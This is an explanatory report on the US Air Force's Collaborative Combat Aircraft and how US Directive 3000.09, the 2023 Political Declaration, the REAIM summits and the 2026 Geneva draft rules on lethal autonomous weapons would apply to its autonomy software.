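# International diplomacy on autonomous weapons and the US Collaborative Combat Aircraft

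## The aircraft, the US rules on its autonomy and the Geneva talks before 2023

Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed, jet-powered aircraft that the United States Air Force is buying to fly and fight alongside its crewed fighters. A human pilot gives them tasks, and onboard software works out how to carry them out. The first models carry air-to-air missiles, which raises the question of who or what decides to fire. Governments have argued over the same question in Geneva since 2014, in talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). In those talks, LAWS roughly means weapon systems that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks.

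International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already places some limits on autonomous weapons. Whatever weapon they use, those who plan or carry out an attack must distinguish civilians from military targets, refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and take feasible precautions. Governments disagree about whether weapons that choose their own targets need further rules. The United States launched a non-binding Political Declaration on military AI in 2023, the UN General Assembly has passed resolutions, and experts in Geneva agreed a set of draft provisions in September 2026. A 2012 US policy document, Directive 3000.09, predates all of these, and American delegates used its terms in the Geneva talks.

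### The aircraft

*Vengeance and Fury* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the Air Force expects CCAs to fly many of the missions that crewed fighters fly now. Air combat comes first, with jamming, reconnaissance and ground attack as further roles. Much of the aircraft's appeal is its low price. Frank Kendall, Air Force Secretary until January 2025, aimed for an aircraft costing a quarter to a third as much as an F-35 fighter, or very roughly $25 million to $30 million, though production prices may differ. At the planned price, the service can put more missiles in the air for the same money, and commanders can send the aircraft where losing a pilot would be hard to accept.

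The Air Force buys the airframe and the mission autonomy software separately. Flight software from the aircraft's builder keeps it flying within its limits. The mission autonomy software runs on top of that and determines which route to take, where to point the sensors and how to get into position for a shot. A government-owned interface standard allows one company's software to run on another company's jet, so the Air Force can replace the software without redesigning the aircraft. In the prototype phase, Collins Aerospace supplied the mission autonomy software for the General Atomics aircraft and Shield AI supplied it for the Anduril one. This split matters for arms control because two CCAs that look identical may differ in whether they can attack without a pilot's approval, and a software update can change this for an aircraft already in service.

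The pilot assigns a CCA a task over a data link, such as patrolling an area or following a formation, and the software does the flying. Officials have been less clear about how much control the software will have over weapons. In November 2023 Kendall told the New York Times that insisting on individual human decisions could be the difference between winning and losing, and that adversaries would not accept such a limit. In May 2024, after riding in a test F-16 under AI control, he told the Associated Press that there would always be human oversight when weapons are used. The two statements are compatible, because "oversight" can mean either that a pilot approves every target or that a pilot watches and can call off an attack the software has begun. US policy treats weapons that work in these two ways as different kinds.

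The programme has moved quickly. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew on 27 August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A on 31 October. In June 2026 the Air Force gave both companies production contracts for the first batch, Increment 1, aiming to buy more than 150 aircraft before the end of the decade (DefenseScoop, *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics*, 2026). It awarded software contracts in the same round (Singsit, *US DAF awards contracts for Collaborative Combat Aircraft and software*, 2026). The fiscal 2027 budget request includes $996.5 million for the programme and another $150 million for advance procurement.

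On 14 September 2026, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink raised the goal to at least 500 aircraft in service by 2032 and named the General Atomics model Vengeance and the Anduril model Fury. Trevithick (2026), in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*, described the number as an increase over recently stated plans. Up to six designs could go forward in Increment 2, the second batch, whose concept phase may end by May 2027 (Novelly, 2026, *Up to six designs could move ahead*).

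Both models have now fired a missile. In July 2026 a YFQ-44A launched an inert AIM-120, the standard US medium-range air-to-air missile, at a simulated target. *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Anduril described the shot as an end-to-end strike beyond line of sight. In November the YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay, again at a digital target, over the Mojave Desert. These tests show that the aircraft can carry and release the weapon, but outsiders can learn little from them about autonomy. DefenseScoop's account of the November test covers the missile, the bay and the target but not who authorised the release. Both aircraft are due to take part in the Emerald Flag exercise in December 2026, which Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Prepares To Put Its CCAs To The Test* links to progress on the autonomy software.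 The Air Force has declined to discuss its test plans and promises only "limited details" afterwards.

### Directive 3000.09

US policy does not forbid autonomous weapons. When the Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023, Michael Horowitz, who led the revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The directive classifies weapons by the human's role in choosing targets and requires senior officials to approve some of them.

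The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The system does not have to be lethal to meet this definition. An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon system designed to let an operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. It may find and track potential targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the missile to its target, as long as the operator decides what to attack.

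Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends largely on the term "specific target group", which covers a particular flight of enemy aircraft but not a type of aircraft. A pilot who marks four approaching fighters and tells the CCA to attack them is using a semi-autonomous weapon, even if the software decides which of the four to shoot first and when. A pilot who sends the CCA into a stretch of sky with orders to attack any fighter of a given model is using an autonomous weapon, because the software selects the targets. The AIM-120's own radar seeker does not change these classifications, because the directive counts homing missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous if procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only the targets the operator chose.

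Every such system, including semi-autonomous ones, must be designed to allow the people who command and operate it to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase is deliberately flexible. According to a 2018 US government paper cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the appropriate level varies with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function within one weapon. A human must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but can do so well before it fires and need not control it manually.

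The directive also sets some more concrete requirements. A system must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended, or break off or request further input. The interface must show operators which actions are theirs and which the system will take, and there must be clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testing must assume an enemy who adapts. The hard case for a CCA is a jammed data link. The directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, and calls for reducing the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the mission still succeeds. That leaves room for an aircraft to keep fighting after it loses contact, provided it stays within its limits.

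Autonomous systems also need senior review, twice. Before formal development the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment takes the place of the research official. The reviewers check, among other things, the provision for human judgment, the risk to non-targets, the test results and a legal review of the weapon under the law of war. In cases of urgent military need the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review. There are four exemptions from it:

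| Exempt from senior review | What it might cover on a CCA |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous systems with no autonomous mode | An aircraft that can fire only at targets an operator has selected |
| Operator-supervised systems that engage materiel targets to protect crewed platforms, or installations with personnel, from time-critical or saturation attacks | Shooting down a missile on its way to the pilot's fighter |
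| Operator-supervised systems that engage materiel targets to defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels | Shooting down a missile on its way to the CCA itself, or to another CCA |
| Systems that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel targets | Possibly some kinds of jamming |

The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is wider than the one for crewed platforms because the attack need not be time-critical or a saturation attack. An operator must still be able to intervene, the purpose must be defence, and the targets must be materiel, meaning equipment. An incoming missile qualifies, but it is less clear whether a crewed enemy fighter does, since the directive does not address the case. A CCA that searches for enemy aircraft and selects its targets by itself falls outside all four exemptions.

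If the pilot approves each target, a CCA is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, unless it also has an autonomous mode, even one its pilots plan never to use. The Congressional Research Service says the review also covers some semi-autonomous systems, but the directive's text exempts them. If the pilot does not approve each target, the CCA is an autonomous weapon system, and it is operator-supervised if the pilot watches it and is ready to stop it. New software can also trigger a review. Adding an autonomous mode to a semi-autonomous weapon does so, as does a substantial change to the algorithms, missions or target sets of an autonomous weapon that has already passed, if the change takes it beyond what the reviewers approved.

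The public cannot tell which category the Air Force has chosen for the aircraft. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) noted that the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons go through the approval process. Congress gets more information because it has required an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029, as well as notice of any waiver and of any change to the directive.

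On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the compressed timetable raised serious questions, and warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued that the definitions should be updated rather than rewritten. The deadline fell in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since issued a new text, which could change any of the rules described above.

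Congress may write some of these rules into law first. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would codify the human-judgment standard and the review process. It would also require supervision by human operators, a means of intervention or termination, and records of how a system selected its targets. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. In *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Liang (2026) considered final passage of the Senate language uncertain. For a CCA, these added requirements would matter more than the human-judgment standard, because a supervision requirement directly affects what the aircraft may do once it loses its data link.

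### The Geneva talks to 2022

The directive binds only the US military. The international discussion takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with 128 states parties in 2026. Its restrictions are in five attached protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Advocates of rules on LAWS often point to the protocol on blinding lasers because states agreed to it in 1995, before any army had put such weapons into general use.

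The parties to the CCW take decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. A protocol also binds only the states that consent to it. The United States can therefore keep CCA outside a new protocol either by blocking it or by declining to join it.

Talks on LAWS began in 2014 with informal meetings of experts. At the end of 2016 the parties agreed to set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. It had no agreed definition of LAWS, and delegations disagreed on whether the talks covered only future machines with no human involvement or also weapons already in use. Under the narrower reading, almost any role for a pilot, even setting the task before take-off, would exclude a CCA from the talks.

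In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, which the CCW parties endorsed that November. Under the principles, IHL applies fully to these weapons, humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and states should operate them within a responsible chain of command. Others deal with legal reviews of new weapons, protection against hacking and theft, and risk assessment during design and testing. Another is that the technology should not be described as if it were human. The principles are not binding, and they leave open the central question of how humans must be involved, since involvement "may take various forms" and come at various stages of a weapon's life. An air force could claim to satisfy them whether it relied on careful testing and a pilot's general orders or required approval of every shot.

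By then the United States opposed a ban and saw no need for a new treaty. In a March 2018 paper it argued that automated target identification and engagement could make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian casualties. The argument is fairly strong for air combat, where there are fewer civilians than on the ground, though airliners and friendly aircraft could still be misidentified. American delegates also resisted the phrase "meaningful human control", which many other states and campaigners preferred, and kept to the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment". About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a pre-emptive ban.

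At the CCW's review conference in December 2021, many states wanted a mandate to negotiate binding rules. The United States, Russia and India were among those that did not, and because the CCW works by consensus, the conference could do little more than renew the discussions. The United States had suggested a non-binding code of conduct instead. In March 2022 it joined Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom in proposing principles and good practices based on existing IHL. If the group had adopted that proposal, the CCA programme would have faced few requirements beyond those already in IHL and the directive.

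## The US Political Declaration of 2023 and what became of it

The March 2022 proposal could not advance in Geneva without the consent of every state in the talks. In 2023 the United States avoided the need for consensus by writing its own statement of good practice on military AI and inviting other governments to endorse it.

The State Department unveiled the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea organised. The text covers every military use of AI, from payroll to missiles, so it is much broader than the Geneva talks. Steene and Jenks (2023), in a commentary of the same title, explain that the Declaration does not change the endorsing states' legal obligations or add new ones. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon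 adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped develop the Declaration, and the commentary is openly meant to promote it.

The summit also produced a separate document, the Call to Action, which committed governments to keep discussing responsible military AI and invited them to write national policies. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note from the American Society of International Law, 57 governments, including China, backed the Call to Action. The American declaration still had no public endorsers when that note appeared at the end of October.

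### From the February text to the November text

States endorsed a revised version of the Declaration. On 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had done so, and on 13 November the State Department put the number at 45, not counting the United States.

The February version had twelve points, all of which appear in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. The November version has ten measures and a separate list of commitments. The most conspicuous deletion was a provision that states should keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. The November version does not mention nuclear weapons.

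A smaller deletion matters more for a CCA. The February text called for personnel to exercise "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment", while the November text calls only for "appropriate care". The deleted words are the central standard of Directive 3000.09, so on this point the Declaration sets a lower standard for its endorsers than US policy sets for the US military.

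The drafters also loosened the passage on switching systems off. Under the February text, states were to build military AI so that they could disengage or deactivate a system that behaved in unintended ways. The November text calls for "appropriate safeguards" and gives disengagement and deactivation as examples. The drafters also dropped requests that states publish their principles and discuss how to apply the practices to exports. Instead, endorsers promise to release "appropriate information" about what they have done. Additions include a warning about over-reliance on machines, encouragement to use AI to protect civilians, and a clause saying that the Declaration does not prejudice talks elsewhere.

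The softer wording probably made it easier for other governments to sign. In *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), CNAS, a Washington think tank, urged the United States to keep pushing for consensus on the nuclear language, which suggests that the language did not have enough support in 2023.

### The ten measures and a CCA

Four of the measures describe general good practice. Under these, states should have their armed forces adopt the principles, reduce unintended bias, ensure that staff take appropriate care, and develop AI with methods and records that their own defence personnel can audit. Steene and Jenks note that the audit measure does not require states to give access to anyone outside their defence establishments.

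The other six bear more directly on a CCA:

| Subject | What the Declaration asks | Did Directive 3000.09 already require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", to keep use within international law | Yes, and other Pentagon rules require legal reviews of new weapons generally |
| Senior oversight | Have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence AI | Partly: it requires two senior reviews of autonomous weapons, with exemptions |
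| Defined uses | Give each system explicit, well-defined uses and engineer it for them | Yes, through the Pentagon's AI ethical principles, which the directive incorporates |
| Testing | Test rigorously within those uses and across the whole life cycle | Yes, including new tests after software changes |
| Training | Teach those who use a system, or approve its use, what it can and cannot do | Yes, for operators and commanders |
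| Disengagement | Adopt safeguards against failure, for example the ability to disengage or deactivate a system | Yes, in firmer terms |

The Declaration may go further than the directive on senior oversight. The directive exempts a CCA from review if it can fire only at targets its pilot has selected, but such a CCA is still a weapon with AI on board, so it plausibly counts as a "high-consequence" application under the Declaration. Steene and Jenks read the Declaration's oversight measure as calling for something more specific than general oversight of the defence establishment, and give the directive's reviews as an example. In practice the difference may be slight, because senior officials already watch a programme of this size closely. The measure also stops at deployment and does not deal with how a pilot uses the aircraft.

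The measures on defined uses and testing matter because the Air Force can replace a CCA's mission autonomy software. Testing an air-combat program shows little about how a ground-attack program will behave, even on the same jet. An air force that followed the Declaration would define the new use and test the software for it before deploying the aircraft. If the software learns or updates continuously, states should also monitor whether critical safety features have degraded. The Declaration sets no passing standard for these tests, and Steene and Jenks say only that testing should be more rigorous when the consequences of failure are more serious.

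The Declaration calls for training to counter automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much and approve its recommendations without thinking. A fighter pilot who flies one aircraft while directing several others is clearly at risk of it. If the software proposes a target and the pilot has seconds to decide, approval could become a reflex. The Declaration does not limit how many aircraft one pilot may direct or set a minimum time for a decision.

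A jammed data link is again the hard case for disengagement. The Declaration does not say that a human must be able to stop the aircraft. Steene and Jenks illustrate the disengagement measure with automatic self-destruct systems on space rockets, which react faster than a person could. On that reading, a CCA that detects its own malfunction and breaks off the attack would have a suitable safeguard, even if its pilot could no longer reach it.

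The Declaration prohibits nothing. It does not define LAWS or call any type of weapon unacceptable, and it describes autonomy only as "a spectrum" that involves operating without further human intervention after activation. It provides for no inspections, reporting schedule or response to a state that ignores the measures. An air force could let a CCA find and attack enemy fighters without a pilot's approval and still satisfy all ten measures, as long as it had reviewed and tested the aircraft, trained its people and installed safeguards.

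### Supporters and critics

Supporters liked the Declaration because it was practical and quick, and because governments that refuse a treaty, such as the United States, could still join. At the Hague summit Bonnie Jenkins, then the State Department's under secretary for arms control, called the American approach "responsible speed", meaning that militaries should pursue the benefits of AI with attention to safety and the law of war. Within nine months of the launch, 46 states, including the United States, had agreed on a text, while the Geneva group had still not agreed on a definition of LAWS.

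Steene and Jenks called the Declaration a first step, after which the endorsing states would share what they had learned. CNAS placed more weight on which states had endorsed it, because they included countries that are not US treaty allies, such as Singapore and Libya. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, also praised it, according to The Organization for World Peace.

The Declaration drew some criticism. Gizmodo covered the February text under the title *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI*. An official of Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, called the Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine work towards a treaty.

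Critics are largely right that the Declaration restates US practice. CNAS, which supported the Declaration, acknowledged that the first draft essentially repeated principles from other US policy documents. Steene and Jenks trace the measure on bias to the Pentagon's own AI principles. Endorsement therefore changed very little for the CCA programme. It would change more for a country with no policy on military AI, at least if that country kept its promises.

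It is harder to show that the Declaration drew effort away from binding rules. Austria agreed to help run the endorsers' working groups and has also led the General Assembly's resolutions on LAWS, so endorsing the Declaration did not stop it from pursuing binding rules. Still, governments that opposed a treaty could cite the Declaration when others accused them of doing nothing.

### Endorsers and the states with CCA-type aircraft

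The number of endorsers kept growing for a while. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) reported 47 in late November 2023. By March 2024 there were 54, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

They include several countries that build CCA-type aircraft or may buy them. The table below uses the official list that the U.S. State Department (2023) published in November 2023 under the Declaration's title. The table's last column covers the text from the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain.

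| State | CCA-type aircraft | Endorsed the Declaration | Endorsed the A Coruña text |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A | Yes | No |
| Australia | MQ-28 Ghost Bat, from Boeing's Australian arm | Yes | Yes |
| Turkey | Kızılelma, from the Turkish company Baykar | Yes | Yes |
| Netherlands | Signed a letter of intent in October 2025 to join the US programme | Yes | Yes |
| China | Several designs, some of which it paraded in September 2025 | No | No |
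| Russia | S-70 Okhotnik, a heavy drone meant to fly with the Su-57 fighter | No | No |

The Dutch letter is a step towards taking part in the US programme rather than an order for aircraft. Germany, Japan and South Korea, which also endorsed the Declaration, are developing or planning similar aircraft.

Some accounts wrongly name China as an endorser, perhaps because it backed the Call to Action at the summit where the United States launched the Declaration. Amber Wang of the South China Morning Post noted in November 2023 that China had not endorsed the Declaration, and The Asia Business Daily's *46 Countries Including South Korea and the US Urge Responsible Use* reported that neither China nor Russia had joined.

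The Declaration could give the US programme and its partners a common baseline. If the Netherlands flew American-designed CCAs, both governments would already have promised to test the software and train the pilots. But Chinese and Russian aircraft are among those a CCA would be most likely to meet in a major war, and the Declaration places no expectations on either country. This imbalance puts the United States at little disadvantage, since the measures mostly match what the Pentagon already required.

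### The Declaration since 2025

The endorsing states held their first plenary meeting in March 2024, when the State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries. They planned three working groups, with Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States as chairs. It is unclear how much those groups have done, or whether the endorsers have met in plenary since President Trump returned to office in January 2025.

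The Declaration has remained visible at the UN. In June 2025 the Secretary-General's report on military AI listed it among the initiatives that states had started. According to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), the report also recorded a concern that such efforts outside the UN could fragment the discussion. In December 2025, however, the United States voted against a General Assembly resolution on military AI sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea, the two countries behind the REAIM summits. Both had endorsed the Declaration.

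The United States had supported those summits until then. It was one of 63 states that adopted a Blueprint for Action at the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025), an earlier edition of the same yearbook chapter. China, India and Israel attended but declined to join, and the organisers did not invite Russia.

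The third REAIM summit met in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. By the close, only 35 of the 85 countries attending had backed its outcome document, Pathways to Action, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Delegates told Reuters that strained relations between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). Three weeks later, the count had reached 40. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, noted that this was the first REAIM outcome document that neither power supported. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 states.

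Much of the REAIM text resembles the American declaration. Both are non-binding and recommend legal reviews, operator training and testing against defined uses. The REAIM text goes further on records, recommending audit trails, incident reporting and clear procedures for investigations. If a CCA attacked the wrong aircraft, these would help investigators determine whether the pilot, the software or the missile's seeker had caused the mistake. But the text has no measure on disengaging or deactivating a system that misbehaves.

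It is unclear why the United States refused to sign. An analyst quoted in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* argued that both powers worry about secrecy and about rivals who would break rules that nobody can verify. Those worries would be a strong reason to avoid a treaty, but they are a less convincing reason to reject a voluntary text, especially since the United States had already promoted a similar one. The summit document may also have been harder to sign because it refers approvingly to wider UN work and takes note of the resolution that Washington had opposed two months earlier. The summit ended with no indication of whether there would be a fourth.

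## The rules drafted in Geneva, 2024 to September 2026, applied to a CCA

The Geneva group began drafting while states were endorsing the Political Declaration. In November 2023 the CCW parties instructed the GGE to agree by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding in advance whether that instrument would be binding, and to report to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. Because the mandate left the instrument's nature open, governments that wanted a treaty and governments that opposed one could work on the same text.

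The group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch. In 2024 he suggested a "rolling text" that combined states' proposals, and delegations worked on it for two and a half years, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026. On the last afternoon he proposed stopping the clock, a custom that lets a conference run past its deadline. The talks ended in the early hours of 5 September 2026, although the report is officially dated 4 September.

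The set of elements is not legally binding. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that "must" in the text reflects only duties a state already has, and that references to human control set no new legal standard. A CCA programme would face new legal limits only if states later turned the elements into a binding protocol and the country flying the aircraft joined it.

### Three versions of the text

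The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025, was the starting point for the final year. The chair circulated a draft report on 7 July 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes that draft paragraph by paragraph in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), and Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists the draft's measures on human control. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news weekly Hankyoreh21, gives the most detailed comparison of the adopted report with the chair's version of June 2026.

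| Subject | December 2025 | July 2026 draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using LAWS whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires | Ban | Ban | No separate ban |
| Making, acquiring or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with IHL | States are to refrain | Provision kept | No provision |
| Human role | Human judgement and control | Human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |
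| Changes to mission parameters | Significant changes need a human | Only a human may change targets or parameters | No provision, according to Hankyoreh21 |
| Number of attacks a system makes by itself | States should limit it | States should limit it | No provision |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | No mention of these terms | Requirement | No mention of these terms |
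| Review of changes that affect targeting | Yes | Yes, in the June version | No provision |

Some of the substance survived in the adopted report, which Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says restricts systems that cannot comply with international law. The corresponding ban in the December text covered weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot be used lawfully. A CCA with ordinary air-to-air missiles is unlikely to fall into any of these groups, since it can plainly be used in lawful ways.

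Paragraph 36 still calls for control and human judgement to ensure that the use of LAWS complies with the law, and still lists measures to achieve this. The earlier versions called for a responsible chain of command, limits on target types, duration and area, and a way to deactivate the weapon. Neither Hankyoreh21 nor Human Rights Watch lists these measures among the deletions, so they probably remain in some form.

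The fate of the rule on mission parameters is less certain. Hankyoreh21 reports that it disappeared, but hours before the adoption Turkey was still interpreting paragraph 36(d) as a rule on mission parameters. Delegations may have cut the rule that night, or softened it so much that the magazine considered it gone.

For a CCA, the most relevant deletion may be the call to review changes that affect how a system identifies, selects and engages targets. New mission autonomy software could change all three without altering the airframe. The adopted report still covers legal reviews of weapons, but it no longer states that such an update calls for one. The US military has its own rule on this in Directive 3000.09, but other countries with CCA-type aircraft may not have one.

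### The last week of talks

Most of the cuts came between 31 August and 4 September. Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. Human Rights Watch named Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. The group also says that references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons were removed, and that the text was narrowed from international law as a whole to IHL.

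Israel and the United States objected to the ban on using LAWS whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. Israel wanted to keep only the word "limit". It argued that IHL requires attackers to make a reasonable estimate of harm from the information they have, but does not require them to foresee a weapon's effects as a condition of using it. The United States considered the ban redundant because another provision already required lawful use. Austria replied that the ban had been in the text for a long time without objection and fully reflected existing law. If Austria and the United States were right that the law already covered the point, deleting the ban changes no state's obligations, but it removes a clear statement that future negotiators could have built on.

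IHL does not, however, spell out any equivalent to the terms on predictability and traceability. Russia, India and Israel said that terms such as explainability and traceability were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham then offered definitions, including one of traceability as recording and preserving a system's inputs, outputs and actions so that people can reconstruct them. Turkey objected that absolute predictability is unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for it. All four terms were removed from the draft.

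Delegates also spent much of the week on the order of the words "control" and "human judgement". Pakistan had explained in 2025 that judgement covers questions such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, while control is the ability to act on the answers by starting, changing or stopping an attack. Hankyoreh21 attributes the removal of "human control" to the United States and others. With "human" attached only to judgement, a government could argue that software may provide the control. That argument would suit an air force that expects to lose contact with its aircraft, because the pilot could judge beforehand and the software could keep the CCA within the limits the pilot set.

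The changes fell short of what some governments wanted, but few threatened to block the result. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 3 September session, Switzerland called the revised draft a minimum basis for moving forward. The American delegate considered it robust enough to build on and said the main remaining task was to state the law accurately.

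### Which systems count as LAWS

Paragraph 25 of the adopted report describes a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator, in a way that results in loss of life. Sub-paragraph (a) deals with targets that people set in advance, (b) deals with uses that do not kill, and (c) allows later changes to the characterisation.

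In December, sub-paragraph (a) had one sentence, under which a system still counts as LAWS if a human sets the parameters of its targets. By the final session, a second sentence excluded attacks on targets that people have chosen themselves. Several delegations thought the exclusion was too broad. Ireland called it a loophole, because an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels. Brazil proposed adding a reference to the time and circumstances of the attack.

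The placement of the word "specific" was also disputed. The chair suggested "specific group of targets", while the ICRC and others preferred "group of specific targets". According to the United Nations transcript of 31 August, Bangladesh explained that the chair's wording could let a system pick individual targets from a broader category, whereas the alternative would require a human to have determined each target.

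On 4 September, before the group adopted the paragraph, the chair recorded his understanding that a system's capabilities matter, regardless of its primary function or the purpose for which its makers designed it. He said the group had considered and rejected proposals based on purpose or primary function. The United Nations transcript of his statement is automatic and unofficial, and it appears to garble a paragraph reference, but these main points are clear.

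The chair also explained the disputed phrase. A specific group of targets is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they give the system only a category or class, and it determines which objects within that class to attack, the system still counts as LAWS. Directive 3000.09 draws a similar line between a flight of enemy aircraft and a type of aircraft.

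No delegation challenged the chair's reading when he invited comments. Only Turkey spoke, and it said for the record that the characterisation is descriptive and leaves future understandings open. The reading is good evidence of what the group meant, but it is not part of the adopted text, and states that negotiate a protocol could depart from it.

Aurel Sari, an international lawyer, sees a further difficulty in the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which suggested that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari argues that the new wording could cover a loose network in which a sensor finds a target, a second node confirms it and a third attacks. The chair maintained that the meaning had not changed.

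CCAs are designed to work in such networks. A CCA that carries only sensors would not be a LAWS by itself, but it could become part of one if it passed targets to an armed CCA that attacked without a pilot's approval.

### Four missions for a CCA

CCAs do not seem to have featured much in the talks, if at all. The December text, the Red Cross paper and the chair's statement do not mention them or "loyal wingman" aircraft, a common name for uncrewed jets that accompany crewed ones. The American and Turkish delegates did not mention them either in their statements of 3 and 4 September, although both countries are developing such aircraft. Delegations may have raised them elsewhere, such as in the informal evening sessions. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, gave delegates some realistic cases to discuss in its *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis*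 (2026) and ran four workshops on them during the final week.

The following analysis therefore applies the adopted text to a CCA, and no government has endorsed this analysis. It assumes the CCA carries air-to-air missiles that can destroy a crewed fighter, so the aircraft can cause loss of life. The answers depend mainly on the installed software.

| Mission | Software can attack only targets that people chose | Software can also choose targets |
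|---|---|---|
| (a) The pilot approves each shot | Not LAWS | LAWS, on the chair's reading |
| (b) The pilot assigns one identified enemy formation | Not LAWS | Probably LAWS |
| (c) The pilot clears the CCA to attack any hostile fighter in a set airspace for 20 minutes | The aircraft cannot do this | LAWS |
| (d) The link fails while the CCA is under attack | Not LAWS, and it cannot choose an attacker to fire at | LAWS |

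If its software could choose targets, the aircraft probably falls under the draft rules, even when a pilot approves every shot. The chair said that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows them. The opposing argument is that a pilot who approves each shot is intervening, so the system is not acting "without intervention" on that mission. That reading is natural in isolation, but it makes coverage depend on how the pilot uses the aircraft that day, which is hard to reconcile with a test based on capability.

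Under the capability test, a CCA with an autonomous mode that the pilot can switch on clearly counts as capable of choosing targets. It is less clear whether the aircraft counts if the air force has locked that mode and only a ground crew can unlock it, or if the software is ready but nobody has loaded it. Almost any armed drone could choose targets after a large enough update, so the test needs a limit. The most workable one is probably to judge the aircraft by the software on board at takeoff.

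In case (a), classification as LAWS would change little during the flight, because the pilot exercises both judgement and control at every shot, unless automation bias weakens them. The elements would matter more before the flight, for legal review, testing and training.

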